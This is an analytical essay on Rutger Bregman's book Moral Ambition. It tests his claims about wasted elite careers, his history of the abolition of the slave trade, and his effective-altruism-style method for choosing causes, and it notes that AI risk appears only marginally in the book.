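# Rutger Bregman's Moral Ambition: its case for world-improving careers and the place of AI risk in it

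## What does Moral Ambition say is wrong with the careers of talented people?

*Moral Ambition* is a book by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who argues that many of the most talented people in rich countries waste their working lives and should work on the world's largest problems instead. Bregman, born in 1988, became known for *Utopia for Realists*, which argues for a universal basic income, a fifteen-hour working week and open borders, and *Humankind*, a history that argues most people are decent. The Dutch journalism platform De Correspondent published the new book as *Morele ambitie* in March 2024. Erica Moore's English translation followed in spring 2025, and the publisher's page, Hachette Book Group's *Moral Ambition*, lists the American release date as 6 May. On his website, Bregman says the book has sold more than 300,000 copies and been translated into 33 languages.

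The book draws a good deal on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and careers do the most good. Some effective altruists give priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Many of them work on AI safety, which is research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. According to a review in One Planete, Benjamin Todd, a prominent effective altruist, had already made a plea much like Bregman's in his 2016 book *80,000 Hours*. The title is the number of hours in a full-time career, a figure Bregman also uses.

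Bregman defines moral ambition as "the will to make the world a wildly better place". It requires both an activist's ideals and the drive and skill of someone who wants to be among the best at what they do.

### The monk and the abolitionist

The prologue is about Matthieu Ricard, who took a doctorate in molecular genetics at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, then left science at 26 to study with Buddhist masters in the Himalayas. In 2001 researchers at the University of Wisconsin scanned his brain and saw extraordinary activity in an area that neuroscientists associate with happiness. Newspapers named him the happiest man in the world. In the Finnish edition, *Moraalinen kunnianhimo* (2024), Bregman converts Ricard's 60,000 hours of meditation into 7,500 working days, or thirty years of full-time work, and says that Ricard did nothing for anybody else in that time.

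Bregman contrasts Ricard with Thomas Clarkson, who gave up his career to help build the British campaign against the slave trade, broke down at 33, and saw Britain outlaw the trade in 1807. Regina Munch, who reviewed the book for Commonweal in April 2026, notes Bregman's guess that Clarkson had a rather depressing brain. That doesn't matter to Bregman, who judges a life far more by what it does for other people than by how it feels to live it.

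The contrast illustrates two standards for a good life, but it is too harsh on Ricard to work as biography. According to Karuna-Shechen's *Headlines at Karuna*, he committed all the royalties from his first book to humanitarian projects in 1997 and founded the charity in 2000, a year before the brain scan. Karuna-Shechen counts 867,300 people in India and Nepal whom it supported "directly and indirectly" in 2024, on a programme budget of $3.0 million. That is about $3.50 a head, so the average benefit may be slight, but it is still much more than doing nothing. Ricard also resists the "happiest man" label, according to On Being's *Matthieu Ricard*.

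### Four ways to spend 2,000 weeks

Bregman's first chapter sorts working lives on a grid, with idealism along one side and ambition along the other.

People with little ambition and little idealism end up in what the anthropologist David Graeber called bullshit jobs, writing reports that no one reads or managing colleagues who don't need a manager. Bregman also includes in this group people who dream of retiring young on income from property or cryptocurrency.

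Bregman describes consultants, bankers, corporate lawyers and many entrepreneurs as ambitious but not very idealistic. They want to be the best, but they measure success by title, salary and the view from the office. He came across one prize-winning young founder who sells subscriptions for electric toothbrush heads. He wonders what such people might have done about the 5.4 million infants and small children who die each year of easily preventable diseases.

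Bregman is as impatient with idealists who have little ambition as he is with the bankers. These idealists include the online activist with a large following and no organisation, and the part-timer who has found a passion and hopes above all to leave a small footprint. He remarks that you can have so little effect that you might as well not have existed.

Bregman wants to fill the remaining corner, which is high on both counts. His model is the young lawyers whom the consumer advocate Ralph Nader drew to Washington around 1970. Bregman said at Stanford that a third of Harvard Law School had at one point applied to work for Nader.

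Stripped of its stories, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A career lasts about 2,000 working weeks, and no one can buy more of them.
2. Many able people spend those weeks on work that is pointless, harmful, or worth far less than what they could be doing.
3. Ability, education and financial security bring a duty to use them against serious suffering and injustice.
4. So able and secure people in such jobs should change course.

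Bregman sees no need to preach to cleaners, nurses, teachers and bus drivers, who keep a country running, and he doesn't blame the half of the world that lives on less than seven dollars a day for lacking a grand career plan. He criticizes people with good degrees and a choice of career, and one can check, at least in part, whether they really waste their talent.

### Is the talent really wasted?

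Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used answers from 100,000 workers in 47 countries and found that about 8 percent regard their job as socially useless, while another 17 percent have doubts. According to Money, interviewers in the 2015 round put the statement "my job is useful to society" to more than 27,000 workers, and the researchers counted anyone who disagreed as holding a useless job. About three quarters agreed. Dur and van Lent later found coding errors in their data, but they explain in *Corrigendum* that these affect the trend over time and leave the main 2015 figures intact.

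In the book, Bregman separates the 8 percent of workers who call their job useless from the 17 percent who won't say it is useful. In an interview with Big Think, he added the two groups together and said that around a quarter of workers in rich countries believe their job is useless. That is about three times the survey's figure, because the 17 percent didn't call their job useless. The survey also covers everyone, not just talented people, and workers can overestimate or underestimate the value of their work.

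Bregman writes that 45 percent of Harvard's students go into finance or consulting. The figure is lower now. The Harvard Crimson found that among members of the Class of 2025 who were entering the workforce, 21 percent were going into finance, 14 percent into consulting and 18 percent into technology. Since many seniors go on to graduate school or have no plans yet, finance and consulting together drew less than a quarter of the whole class. The share also changes with the economy. Bhayani, in *Surveying the Class*, reported 47 percent in 2007 and only about a fifth two years later, after the banking crash. AI may be changing it again. In The Harvard Crimson's survey of the Class of 2026 (2026), around 70 percent of those going into consulting expected AI to reduce their job prospects. The Chicago Maroon's *Here's Where the Class of 2026 Is Headed After Graduation* (2026) explains that the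 University of Chicago now counts some technology careers under finance or consulting, which also makes it harder to compare years.

So Bregman is right that a large share of an elite graduating class takes these jobs, though "nearly half" comes from a boom year. Many of them don't mean to stay. The 2025 seniors most often chose health, law and academia when asked where they hoped to be in ten years. Bregman would answer that such hopes mean little, because people who have settled into a comfortable life generally don't go back. The survey can't settle this because it doesn't track where people end up.

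Bregman needs separate evidence that the work is bad for society, so he cites estimates of the damage in dollars. He writes that a corporate lawyer does about $30,000 of damage to society each year, and a commercial banker more than $100,000. He credits the economist Benjamin Lockwood and two colleagues. Their study, *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2017), examines how income tax affects people's choice of profession, but it expresses the harm as a share of all income in the economy. The dollar amounts match a conversion in *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), published by 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that Todd co-founded.

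The quantity measured is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that a job creates for people who are not party to it. 80,000 Hours divided a whole profession's externality by that profession's share of national income, then multiplied the result by the average income in the job.

| Profession | Externality, share of all income | Profession's share of income | Mean income | Externality per job |
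|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | +9.7% | 1.1% | $107,782 | +$950,440 |
| Teaching | +6.9% | 3.5% | $66,300 | +$130,706 |
| Consulting and IT | 0 | 3.7% | $96,200 | $0 |
| Law | −0.2% | 2.2% | $343,200 | −$31,200 |
| Finance | −1.5% | 4.6% | $318,933 | −$104,000 |

Everything depends on the first column of numbers, and Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl explain in their 2015 draft where these come from. For law, they used a 1991 regression across countries that relates economic growth to what students study. For finance, they took the fees that investors pay to funds that try to beat the market, subtracted what passive funds would have charged, and treated the whole difference as waste, reasoning that share and bond prices have become no more informative since 1960. For consulting, they entered zero because consultants in a field experiment seemed to earn about as much as the value they added.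 They also entered zero where they found no research at all, as with medicine.

These figures don't quite support Bregman's claim. The law figure covers all lawyers and judges, not just corporate lawyers. The finance figure measures the cost of stock-picking, which commercial bankers don't do. Both figures also use mean incomes, which a few very high earners pull up. Lockwood and colleagues assume that each dollar earned does about 10 cents of harm in law and 33 cents in finance. A lawyer on the median income of $113,000 would then do about $11,000 of harm, and a finance worker on the median of $85,000 about $28,000.

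The economists themselves call their inputs "highly uncertain extrapolations". The table's entry for research averages three estimates. Putting each through the same formula separately gives values from about $290,000 to $2 million a year for what a researcher is worth to everyone else. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to take the numbers literally and guessed that most of the true values lie closer to zero, though in a similar order. Boris Smus, a software engineer, similarly calls the claim "directionally correct" but the figures "very fishy" in his review, *Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman*.

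The order of the professions seems believable, but the dollar amounts don't. Bregman's argument doesn't depend on the amounts. He grants that most consultants add value, but complains that they add far less than they could. Economists call this opportunity cost, and Bregman reports that Lockwood also considers it much larger than the direct damage.

### What changes when one person quits

The table is also limited as a guide to careers because it describes the average worker in a profession. A person choosing a job needs to know their counterfactual impact, which is the difference they make compared with what would have happened without them.

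Suppose a law firm has one opening and two equally able applicants, Anna and Ben. If Anna takes the job, she does $31,200 of damage a year. If she turns it down, Ben takes it and does the same damage, so her refusal saves society nothing. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the firm would leave the post empty without her, her refusal saves society an expected $6,240 a year, a fifth of $31,200.

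Now let Anna join a charity, where she brings about $200,000 of benefit a year. The runner-up for that job would have managed $180,000, so Anna adds $20,000. Her whole change of career comes to about $26,000 a year, where simply adding up the headline figures would have given $231,000. (If the runner-up goes off and does something useful elsewhere, the total rises again. These sums never quite end.)

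Bregman's case still holds, but it has to change. Leaving a bad job achieves little in itself. The benefit comes from taking up work that nobody equally good was about to do, which is one reason he wants people to pick causes that others overlook.

The same reasoning can also favor a career in banking. 80,000 Hours estimated that a dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation does as much good as making a random American 80 dollars richer. If so, a financier could make up for $104,000 of damage by giving the foundation $1,300. The factor of 80 is a rough judgment, but even if it is wrong, a banker who donates a tenth of a large salary may do more good than many people who quit in disgust.

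### Is it too much to ask?

The objection that reviewers press hardest concerns people who live quietly, look after those they love and improve the place they live in. Munch mostly agrees with Bregman, and she admits that his remark about cheese knives stung. But she asks what becomes of such people, and whether patience and humility are virtues or just get in the way. She finds no room in the book for Thérèse of Lisieux's advice to do small things with great love.

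Sigal Samuel of Vox raised a related worry with Bregman in an interview that Earth News Trending (2025) republished. The philosopher Susan Wolf had argued that a moral saint who spends every hour helping the hungry and the sick never gets to read Victorian novels or play the oboe, and that such a life seems "strangely barren". Bregman replied that a great many people do work they consider meaningless and then swipe through TikTok, so he sees little danger that his readers will go too far. He may well be right, but his reply doesn't address Wolf's question of whether the ideal is a good one.

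The epilogue goes further, according to Commonweal's review. Bregman concedes that burnout is real and that Clarkson's breakdown helped no one, and he says people need friends, family, joy and dessert. He describes an effective altruist who as a child felt guilty about going out for ice cream while others suffered, and who told her worried father that her happiness was not the point. Bregman concludes that anyone who has declared ice cream a sin has missed something fundamental about the meaning of life.

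Munch agrees, but reasonably asks on what basis Bregman says so. If rest matters because exhausted reformers get less done, then ice cream is only a means to more work, and a daughter who spends ten years nursing her father still counts for very little. If joy and love matter for their own sake, then her ten years and Ricard's thirty look less like a waste. Bregman excuses nurses because the country would stop without them, but he doesn't excuse people who do the same work at home unpaid. He comes closest in the first chapter, where he tells readers with a nine-to-five job, two children and a mortgage that the book is not for them, then dares them to prove him wrong.

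## What does the book learn from abolitionists and other reformers, and do reviewers accept it?

Clarkson is Bregman's main evidence that one person who gives up a career can change history. In Prospect's *Rutger Bregman* (2025), Bregman credits him with "the exact right mix of idealism and vanity". He bases much of his advice to readers on how the British campaign won. He gets much of that history right, but the weak part is his story about dead sailors, which he says greatly surprised him.

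### From a student essay to an Act of Parliament

Clarkson was a young Cambridge man headed for the Church when he wrote an essay on servitude. According to Project Manifest's *Thomas Clarkson 1760 1846 a militant abolitionist* (2023), he read Anthony Benezet and John Wesley on the cruelty of the slave trade and resolved to spend his life ending it. He thought facts and figures would show the British what their country was doing.

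On 22 May 1787, twelve men met in a London printing shop and formed a committee against the slave trade. According to Saul David in *Cry Freedom*, nine were Quakers and three were Anglicans. Clarkson records in *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition* that they declared that ending slavery itself was not one of their aims.

The committee sent Clarkson to the slave ports that summer. Peter Marshall (1968), in *The Anti-Slave Trade Movement in Bristol*, describes his work in Bristol, the first port he visited. Local Quakers introduced him to witnesses, and a sympathetic merchant got him access to the muster rolls, which list a ship's crew. He used them to confirm that 32 seamen had died on the last voyage of the Brothers. Nineteen times, in the early hours, he watched landlords and ships' mates ply sailors with drink or run them into debt, until a slave voyage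 was the only alternative to prison. Former slave captains shunned him. Marshall takes most of this from Clarkson's own *History*, and Brycchan Carey mentions complaints that Clarkson overplayed his part in the campaign.

Clarkson had more trouble persuading people to testify than finding people who knew something. On one tour of more than 1,600 miles, he talked to 47 people with useful evidence and persuaded nine of them to give it officially. Witnesses got scared when he took out his pen and ink, so he memorised his questions and wrote down the answers afterwards. Wisbech Museum credits him with interviewing 20,000 sailors, which would mean about eight a day for seven years. He also filled a chest with shackles and thumbscrews, along with African cloth and seeds to show that Britain could trade in goods instead of people.

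The public responded quickly, sending the House of Commons 103 petitions in the 1788 session. In 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade from 1796, but the House of Lords stalled, and war with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous. In *Henry Dundas*, Stephen Mullen (2021) counts more than 583,000 Africans whom British ships carried off between 1793 and the end of the trade.

Clarkson wore himself out. During the early inquiries he often wrote ten or twelve letters a day, and he sometimes travelled 200 miles in a week at night to question witnesses. After his breakdown at 33, he left the campaign for more than a decade. He rejoined the committee shortly before the Abolition Act received royal assent on 25 March 1807.

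### Did dead sailors win the argument?

In Bregman's account, as Commonweal's reviewer retells it, Clarkson first pleaded with the public to consider what enslaved people suffered. When that failed, he publicised the fact that 20 percent of a slave ship's crew died on each voyage, a higher rate than among the captives. The public was enraged and politicians began to change their minds. Bregman told Yascha Mounk (2025), in *Rutger Bregman on How to Live a Moral Life*, that the prime minister, William Pitt, was deeply impressed to hear that "our boys" were dying. Psychologists call this moral reframing, which means arguing for the same conclusion in different ways to suit different audiences.

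The 20 percent figure for sailors' deaths is sound enough, as BBC's *Documenting the evidence* gives the same average. But comparing it with the captives' death rate makes the sailors' claim to sympathy look stronger than it is. Christer Petley (2015), in *The Royal Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition*, estimates that about one in ten Africans died on the crossing, and many more in the three years after they landed. The sailors' figure covers a whole round trip, while the Africans' covers only one leg of it.

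A bigger problem is that Clarkson learned of the sailors' deaths in Bristol within weeks of the committee's first meeting, before any public appeal had time to fail. He also kept making the moral case afterwards. In the autumn of 1791 he toured the country with copies of his abstract of the evidence, and according to the biographical article *Thomas Clarkson*, he found people in every town who had given up sugar in protest. UK Parliament's *The evidence* credits the testimony about African suffering with winning over "armies of supporters".

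Petley explains that the sailor argument answered defenders of the slave trade, who called it a "nursery" for seamen because the Royal Navy took its men from merchant ships in wartime. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, used Clarkson's figures to reply that the trade was their grave. The abolitionists had already won on morality, and even Bryan Edwards, a Jamaican slaveholder, admitted that the trade "may be very wicked". But they needed an answer like this because many members of Parliament still thought that Britain's wealth and safety depended on the trade.

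Wilberforce made his case in 1789, but the slave trade went on for another eighteen years. Pitt supported abolition for most of that time, and the trade was still legal when he died. The argument about sailors wasn't enough as long as France had rich sugar colonies and a strong navy.

Enslaved people did much to change that. They rebelled in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791, wrecked its sugar industry, beat Napoleon's army and in 1804 declared the independent state of Haiti. British ministers began to see newly imported Africans as likely rebels. Britain's victory at Trafalgar in 1805 also eased fear of the French navy. When Lord Grenville, by then prime minister, brought the abolition bill to the Lords, he warned the planters that "the danger is at your own door". The Lords passed it by 100 votes to 34.

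The Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806, which stopped British traders from supplying other countries' colonies, would be a better example for Bregman. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* says that its backers argued for it on purely economic grounds, as a way to hurt foreign competitors, and that it ended between two thirds and three quarters of the British trade. HistoryNet adds that the West Indian interest voted for it. Wilberforce and his allies seemed to pay the bill little attention, which UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* calls a clever strategy, and their opponents realised what it meant only at the third reading. The abolitionists did win with arguments about British self-interest, but the arguments that worked had little to do with sailors' deaths.

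Other people also deserve more credit than a story about Clarkson gives them. Bristol's Quakers were distributing Benezet's tract against the trade in 1785, two years before the London committee existed. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain with it, giving readers a rare chance to learn about slavery from a man who had lived it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, considers Clarkson the most important person in the English movement from beginning to end, but points out that the abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted.

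### Act early, find allies, win

Bregman's first rule is to have a low threshold for acting. He illustrates it with the Dutch wartime resistance, particularly Arnold Douwes, who risked his life to find hiding places for Jews. Brown's work gives the rule some support. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it, and Brown thinks most of us treat most moral problems this way.

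The next rule is to work in a small, committed group. Bregman told Prospect that his favourite quotation is one attributed to the anthropologist Margaret Mead, which says that only small groups of thoughtful, committed citizens have ever changed the world. He tells readers to "join a cult, or start your own". His models include the Quakers and Nader's Raiders, the young lawyers who worked with Nader and won reforms in areas such as road safety, banking and pensions.

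Smus lists the concrete working methods that Bregman takes from Nader. One is to give reporters a finished scoop, with phone numbers for the sources, because most won't dig for themselves. Another is to lobby the staff of members of Congress, who have more time and idealism than their bosses. The others are to look for whistleblowers in middle management or below, to read the dull documents because that is where the money is, and to let other people take the credit.

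The book's lessons from reformers don't depend on the cause being good. In *Moraalijulkkis eksyksissä*, a review in a Finnish adult-education journal, Pekka Kanerva (2025) was appalled that the book's model of a cult is the circle around the investor Peter Thiel, which includes Elon Musk. Kanerva suspects that these men have already done more harm than the book's readers will ever do good.

Bregman's third rule is that winning is a moral duty. He calls people who break it Noble Losers, because they hold the right opinions but don't act in ways that win. He told Mounk that animals in factory farms and civilians in Gaza don't care who won the debate in the group chat. He wants campaigners to work with people they disagree with on almost everything else.

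Bregman uses Rosa Parks as an example of someone who won. When she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, she was secretary of the local branch of the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, though people often remember her as a tired seamstress who had simply had enough. Local activists turned her arrest into a bus boycott that lasted 381 days, and this probably achieved much more than a lone act of courage would have.

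A Noble Loser is harder to spot at the time than in hindsight. Bregman says that by the 1820s and 1830s the British movement needed young radicals who demanded immediate abolition, while Wilberforce still wanted to phase slavery out. The same uncompromising person might have been a Noble Loser in 1788 and indispensable in 1830. Bregman answers that campaigners need a range of methods and shouldn't get attached to one. That's sensible, but campaigners can't use it to work out whether their own time calls for compromise or radical demands.

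The Quakers don't fit the rule neatly either. Bregman has little patience with moral purity, but the Quakers, who were central to his favourite campaign, started from it. Brown explains that refusing to own slaves became "a kind of purity test" among them, a way to show what made a Quaker different.

### What the success stories leave out

Bregman chooses most of his cases because they succeeded. If ten out of 1,000 small, devoted groups changed the world, a book about those ten would describe devotion in every chapter, but a reader who copied them would have a one percent chance of success. That chance might still be worth taking to end the slave trade, but it is much less encouraging than the stories suggest.

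Bregman does look at some failures. He told Mounk that Dutch abolitionists cared mostly about their own purity, that French ones wrote long essays, and that neither group achieved much. He thinks the British succeeded partly because ten of their committee's twelve founders had built their own companies.

This is a better argument than another inspiring biography, but it is still weak. If ten of the twelve were entrepreneurs and nine were Quakers, at least seven were both, so it is hard to tell whether business skill or Quaker discipline explains their success. Britain also differed from its neighbours in other ways. Brown argues that the American Revolution made the movement possible, because Britons and Americans began to blame each other for slavery. France is also an odd example of a country where nothing happened, because it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, before Napoleon set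 out to restore it.

Devoted people have also done harm. Mounk raised the case of his grandparents, who grew up in poverty in what is now Ukraine and devoted their lives to communism with great courage. Bregman replied that most people would share communism's goals and that its methods were the problem, so reformers should surround themselves with critics and get quick feedback from reality. This is good advice where quick feedback exists, but Clarkson had to wait twenty years for his.

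Smus objects to a broader claim in the book, that every milestone of civilisation began as some subculture's crazy idea. He answers that rich and powerful barons forced Magna Carta on the king to protect their own interests, that diplomats and generals drafted the laws of war, and that state-backed programmes carried out the Green Revolution and wiped out smallpox. In the BBC's *How to start a moral revolution* (2025), one of his Reith Lectures, Bregman instead uses Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist behind the Green Revolution, to show what small groups can do. Both views can be partly right, since Borlaug's new wheat needed governments to spread it, but that means committed individuals aren't enough. In *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, the historian Lawrence Goldman (2025) called the history behind the lectures flawed.

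Munch's objection would apply even if all the history were right. Bregman thinks a win counts even if you persuade people with an argument that isn't your real one. Munch accepts that talking about sailors may have saved countless lives, but she is still uncomfortable with persuading people this way. She says politicians do it too, and that it's one reason we don't trust them.

That is an easy position to take when the argument is true, and the abolitionists were right that sailors were dying. Brown adds that nearly all of them had other purposes that mattered to them as much as slavery did, but he doesn't think this made them insincere.

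But a borrowed argument can require concessions. Grenville called the trade a great injustice, yet he also argued that abolition would keep the sugar colonies safe, which assumed that Britain should keep running them on slave labour. Many abolitionists expected slavery to wither once the supply of captives stopped. Instead, Petley writes, most planters forced more work out of the people they still held, and emancipation did not come until 1834. The abolitionists may have had no better option in 1807, but "a win is a win" leaves out what they had to concede.

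Nader's victories have had drawbacks too. Smus, drawing on *Abundance* by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, points out that the rights to sue and demand further procedure that once stopped a polluting highway can now stop a solar farm, a power line or a block of flats. Bregman blames Nader for helping George W. Bush win the presidency in 2000. Albert Wenger writes in Continuations' *Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman (Book Review)* that Bregman otherwise presents Nader's influence as entirely positive.

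### Individuals or institutions?

Most reviewers still like the book. Munch is grateful to Bregman for trying to get her to do better. The Irish Times' reviewer calls the argument engaging and mostly valid, but unwieldy and sometimes familiar. After a decade around effective altruists, Smus found little new in the book, but says it made him rethink his priorities. Wenger thinks it should be widely read. Even Socialist Standard's *Moral stories* (2026), which rejects Bregman's politics, calls the book "truly compelling".

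Reviewers disagree with the book mainly over politics. Helmer Stoel, in Jacobin's *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral*, thinks Bregman distrusts systemic change and calls the book a shallow exercise in self-help. Howard Moss, the Socialist Standard's reviewer, grants that campaigns can solve some problems but thinks poverty and war will last as long as production for profit does. Kanerva points out that Bregman criticises effective altruists for accepting an extremely unequal system and asks how we might get out of it, but never answers.

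The abolition of the slave trade is a reasonable reply to part of this objection, because the trade was flourishing when the campaign began and Parliament abolished it without abolishing capitalism. It doesn't follow that the same approach would work on poverty, which has no single law to repeal.

In *‘Moral Ambition’ Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough*, the Oxford Political Review's reviewer finds the central argument compelling but complains that the book features entrepreneurs throughout while leaving out government. The reviewer argues that Bregman slides from "individuals have power" to "the only power is individual". The book also leaves out democracy, according to the reviewer, because Bregman assumes his readers already agree with him and offers nothing to someone who just about gets by and resents every tax.

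That last point is good, but "nowhere" is too strong. Clarkson's committee wanted an Act of Parliament, and Nader's advice is largely about how to influence Congress. Bregman also writes about coalitions, such as the one formed when Leah Garcés, an animal rights activist, befriended a struggling chicken farmer, Craig Watts, and joined him in exposing the meat companies. In his interview with Mounk, Bregman said that his organisation, the School for Moral Ambition, was recruiting lobbyists and lawyers to work in Brussels on alternatives to meat. He also defended Extinction Rebellion, whose protests have got his mother arrested, because he thinks climate activists give politicians the momentum to propose laws.

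Wenger, who works with start-up founders, makes the more practical complaint that Bregman relies far too heavily on non-profits and ignores both start-ups and public office. Bregman partly answers the point about start-ups in his interviews. He told Prospect that he now appreciates people who build companies much more than he used to, and he praised animal activists who now raise money to develop meat substitutes.

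Bregman's answer on public office is weaker. His heroes mostly press governments from outside, but someone in government has to write the law and find the votes. Grenville did that in 1807, and he would be a better model than Clarkson for some ambitious readers.

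## How does the book choose causes, and where does AI appear among them?

Bregman chooses causes mainly by a test he calls the three S's. In the extract from Hachette Book Group, he describes a set of problems as sizeable, "often super-solvable" and sorely overlooked.

Effective altruists have long used essentially the same test. They rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, each of which corresponds to one of the S's. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact more than 100 times. Few people could increase their impact that much by getting better at their current job.

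### Three factors that multiply

Effective altruists turn the test into a formula for the good that an extra dollar does:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three fractions on the right measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because someone who can't estimate the left side directly may still be able to estimate each fraction on the right.

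Suppose a foundation has $1 million to spend on either reducing lead paint in one region or fighting a common disease that many governments already fight. The numbers here are invented.

| | Lead paint | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained if someone solved the whole problem | 10 million | 100 million |
| Share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Current spending | $20 million | $10 billion |
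| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 5% | 0.01% |
| Healthy years gained from that $1 million | 25,000 | 200 |

For lead paint, a 5 percent increase in resources solves 0.25 percent of the problem, which is worth 25,000 healthy years. The disease is ten times as large, but the same money does 125 times as much good against lead paint, mainly because so few others are paying for it. (This works only for small additions. The hundredth million would achieve less than the first.)

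Bregman's version is easier to remember, but a reader who treats the three S's as a checklist will make mistakes that the formula avoids. Smus objects that overlooked problems almost never look sizeable at first, so people who want a problem that has already been measured will end up working on the same causes as everyone else. He prefers niche problems that affect a few people profoundly. His example is technology for blind and deaf people, a small market whose products often help everyone, since anyone can have trouble hearing in a loud room.

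Smus is right about the checklist, but in the formula, extreme neglect can make up for small size. A problem can also be enormous before anyone notices it. Part of his objection still holds in practice, because nobody can reliably quantify a problem that nobody has studied.

### What Bregman takes from effective altruism

The fifth chapter, "Learn to weep over spreadsheets", tells the story of Rob Mather, a British businessman who hit the wrong button on his remote control while trying to switch off his television and ended up watching a documentary about a girl with terrible burns. He organised a sponsored swim for her, which grew far beyond his plans. He then used the same approach to raise money for mosquito nets and founded the Against Malaria Foundation.

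Bregman wants readers to learn to feel something about statistics on lives saved, and this is the habit of mind he most clearly takes from effective altruism. Almost everyone feels something for one burned child on television, but hardly anyone does when reading figures on children who didn't catch malaria, although those figures may represent far more lives.

The sixth chapter is about Charity Entrepreneurship, now named Ambitious Impact, which Bregman calls a Hogwarts for do-gooders. The incubator first researches promising ideas for charities, then looks for people to found them. Bregman writes that applicants must forget their passions and abandon their pet causes. One graduate told him that their current cause would probably have ranked last on their list at the start.

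Smus calls this ideal monastic. He struggles to get excited about work that doesn't interest him intellectually, and thinks ignoring that is a mistake. Effective altruists mostly agree, and they usually count personal fit as another factor. If one cause is three times as good as a second but you would do only a quarter as well in it, the second is the better choice. The incubator also selects people for their flexibility, so its graduates' success is weak evidence about what everyone else should do.

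Munch reports in Commonweal that Bregman has mixed feelings about effective altruism but finds a lot to like, and Wenger, in Continuations, calls the chapter on it nicely balanced. Bregman has little disagreement with the movement's calculations and objects mostly to its temperament and politics. He dislikes the guilt of the girl who couldn't enjoy ice cream, and he faults effective altruists for accepting an unequal system.

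According to the EA Forum's *School for Moral Ambition*, Bregman has compared effective altruists to the Quakers, very weird but also very right about some fundamental issues. The School for Moral Ambition, the non-profit he co-founded in 2024, would be the Evangelicals, a broader and more "normie" movement. Bregman admires the abolitionists, so both comparisons are high praise.

The School also has practical ties to the movement. Longterm Wiki's *The School for Moral Ambition — EU Protein Transition Fellowships* records a €400,000 grant in May 2025 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. The School also finds applicants for Ambitious Impact's programme for start-up founders, according to the School's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The founders pledge to give charity at least half of what they personally make above $900,000 when they sell their company, so someone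 who makes $2.9 million would owe at least $1 million. This is close to the old effective altruist idea of earning money to give it away.

### What future generations may condemn

The three S's have a blind spot. In 1780 an Englishman who gave no moral weight to enslaved Africans could have applied the test carefully and concluded that the slave trade was no problem at all. So Bregman also offers a way to find wrongs that a society has stopped noticing. Smus lists the six signs, which Bregman adapts from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah:

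1. We have long heard what is wrong with the practice.
2. We defend it by saying that this is just the way things are.
3. We avoid uncomfortable facts about it.
4. We ridicule its opponents.
5. We find it hard to justify to our children.
6. We suspect that future generations will see it as barbaric.

Factory farming fits well. Philosophers have criticized the treatment of animals for centuries, people often joke about vegans, and few parents would take a child to see a slaughterhouse. Most people who eat chicken would rather not know how the bird lived.

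The industry is hard on farmers too. According to Smus's account of the book, American companies such as Tyson and Perdue own the chicks and the feed, while contract farmers raise the birds as fast as they can. Many of the farmers are poor and deep in debt, and can't get out without selling land that may have been in the family for generations. This helps explain how Garcés, the animal rights activist, could find an ally in a chicken farmer.

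Still, the signs are evidence of how people defend a practice, and a good practice can have lazy defenders. People also ridicule opponents who deserve it, such as campaigners against vaccines. The sixth sign is nearly circular, because anyone who suspects that our descendants will find something barbaric probably already doubts it. The list is a decent way to find candidates, but each one still needs its own argument.

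Smus tries it on two candidate causes of his own, the trade in human attention and the care of old people. He notes that nursing homes are lonely, and that adult children rarely visit and tend to change the subject.

Factory farming's "sizeable" score depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters, and can range from almost nothing to higher than that of any human problem. The reviewer in the Oxford Political Review complains that Bregman never explains why the suffering of others is so bad, or what makes a life worth living once everyone has reached a minimum standard. Such an explanation is hardly needed for malaria, since nearly every moral view favours saving children from it, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has to choose between children, chickens and people who haven't been born yet.

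### Looking for AI in the book

Bregman's definition of moral ambition, quoted in Commonweal, gives four examples of great challenges: climate change, corruption, gross inequality and the next pandemic. Elsewhere the book takes up malaria and other preventable causes of child death, extreme poverty and factory farming, but AI is not among its main causes. The Oxford Political Review finds that most of the work the book recommends is about extreme poverty and living standards.

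According to Smus, Bregman uses the bicycle to show how an invention can do moral good indirectly: it let women move around more freely, which gave them more freedom in society. Smus adds his own suggestion that frontier AI could speed up discoveries of this kind. Wenger writes in Continuations that the book connects moral ambition to humanity's power in the Anthropocene, the age in which people shape the whole planet. AI would fit naturally there, but Wenger doesn't mention Bregman bringing it up.

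By contrast, the podcast announcement *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) introduces an interview with Bregman by mentioning job losses, bioweapons and extinction. It raises the question of whether building a technology that could save or destroy the world is a moral pursuit, and places such questions "at the heart" of the book.

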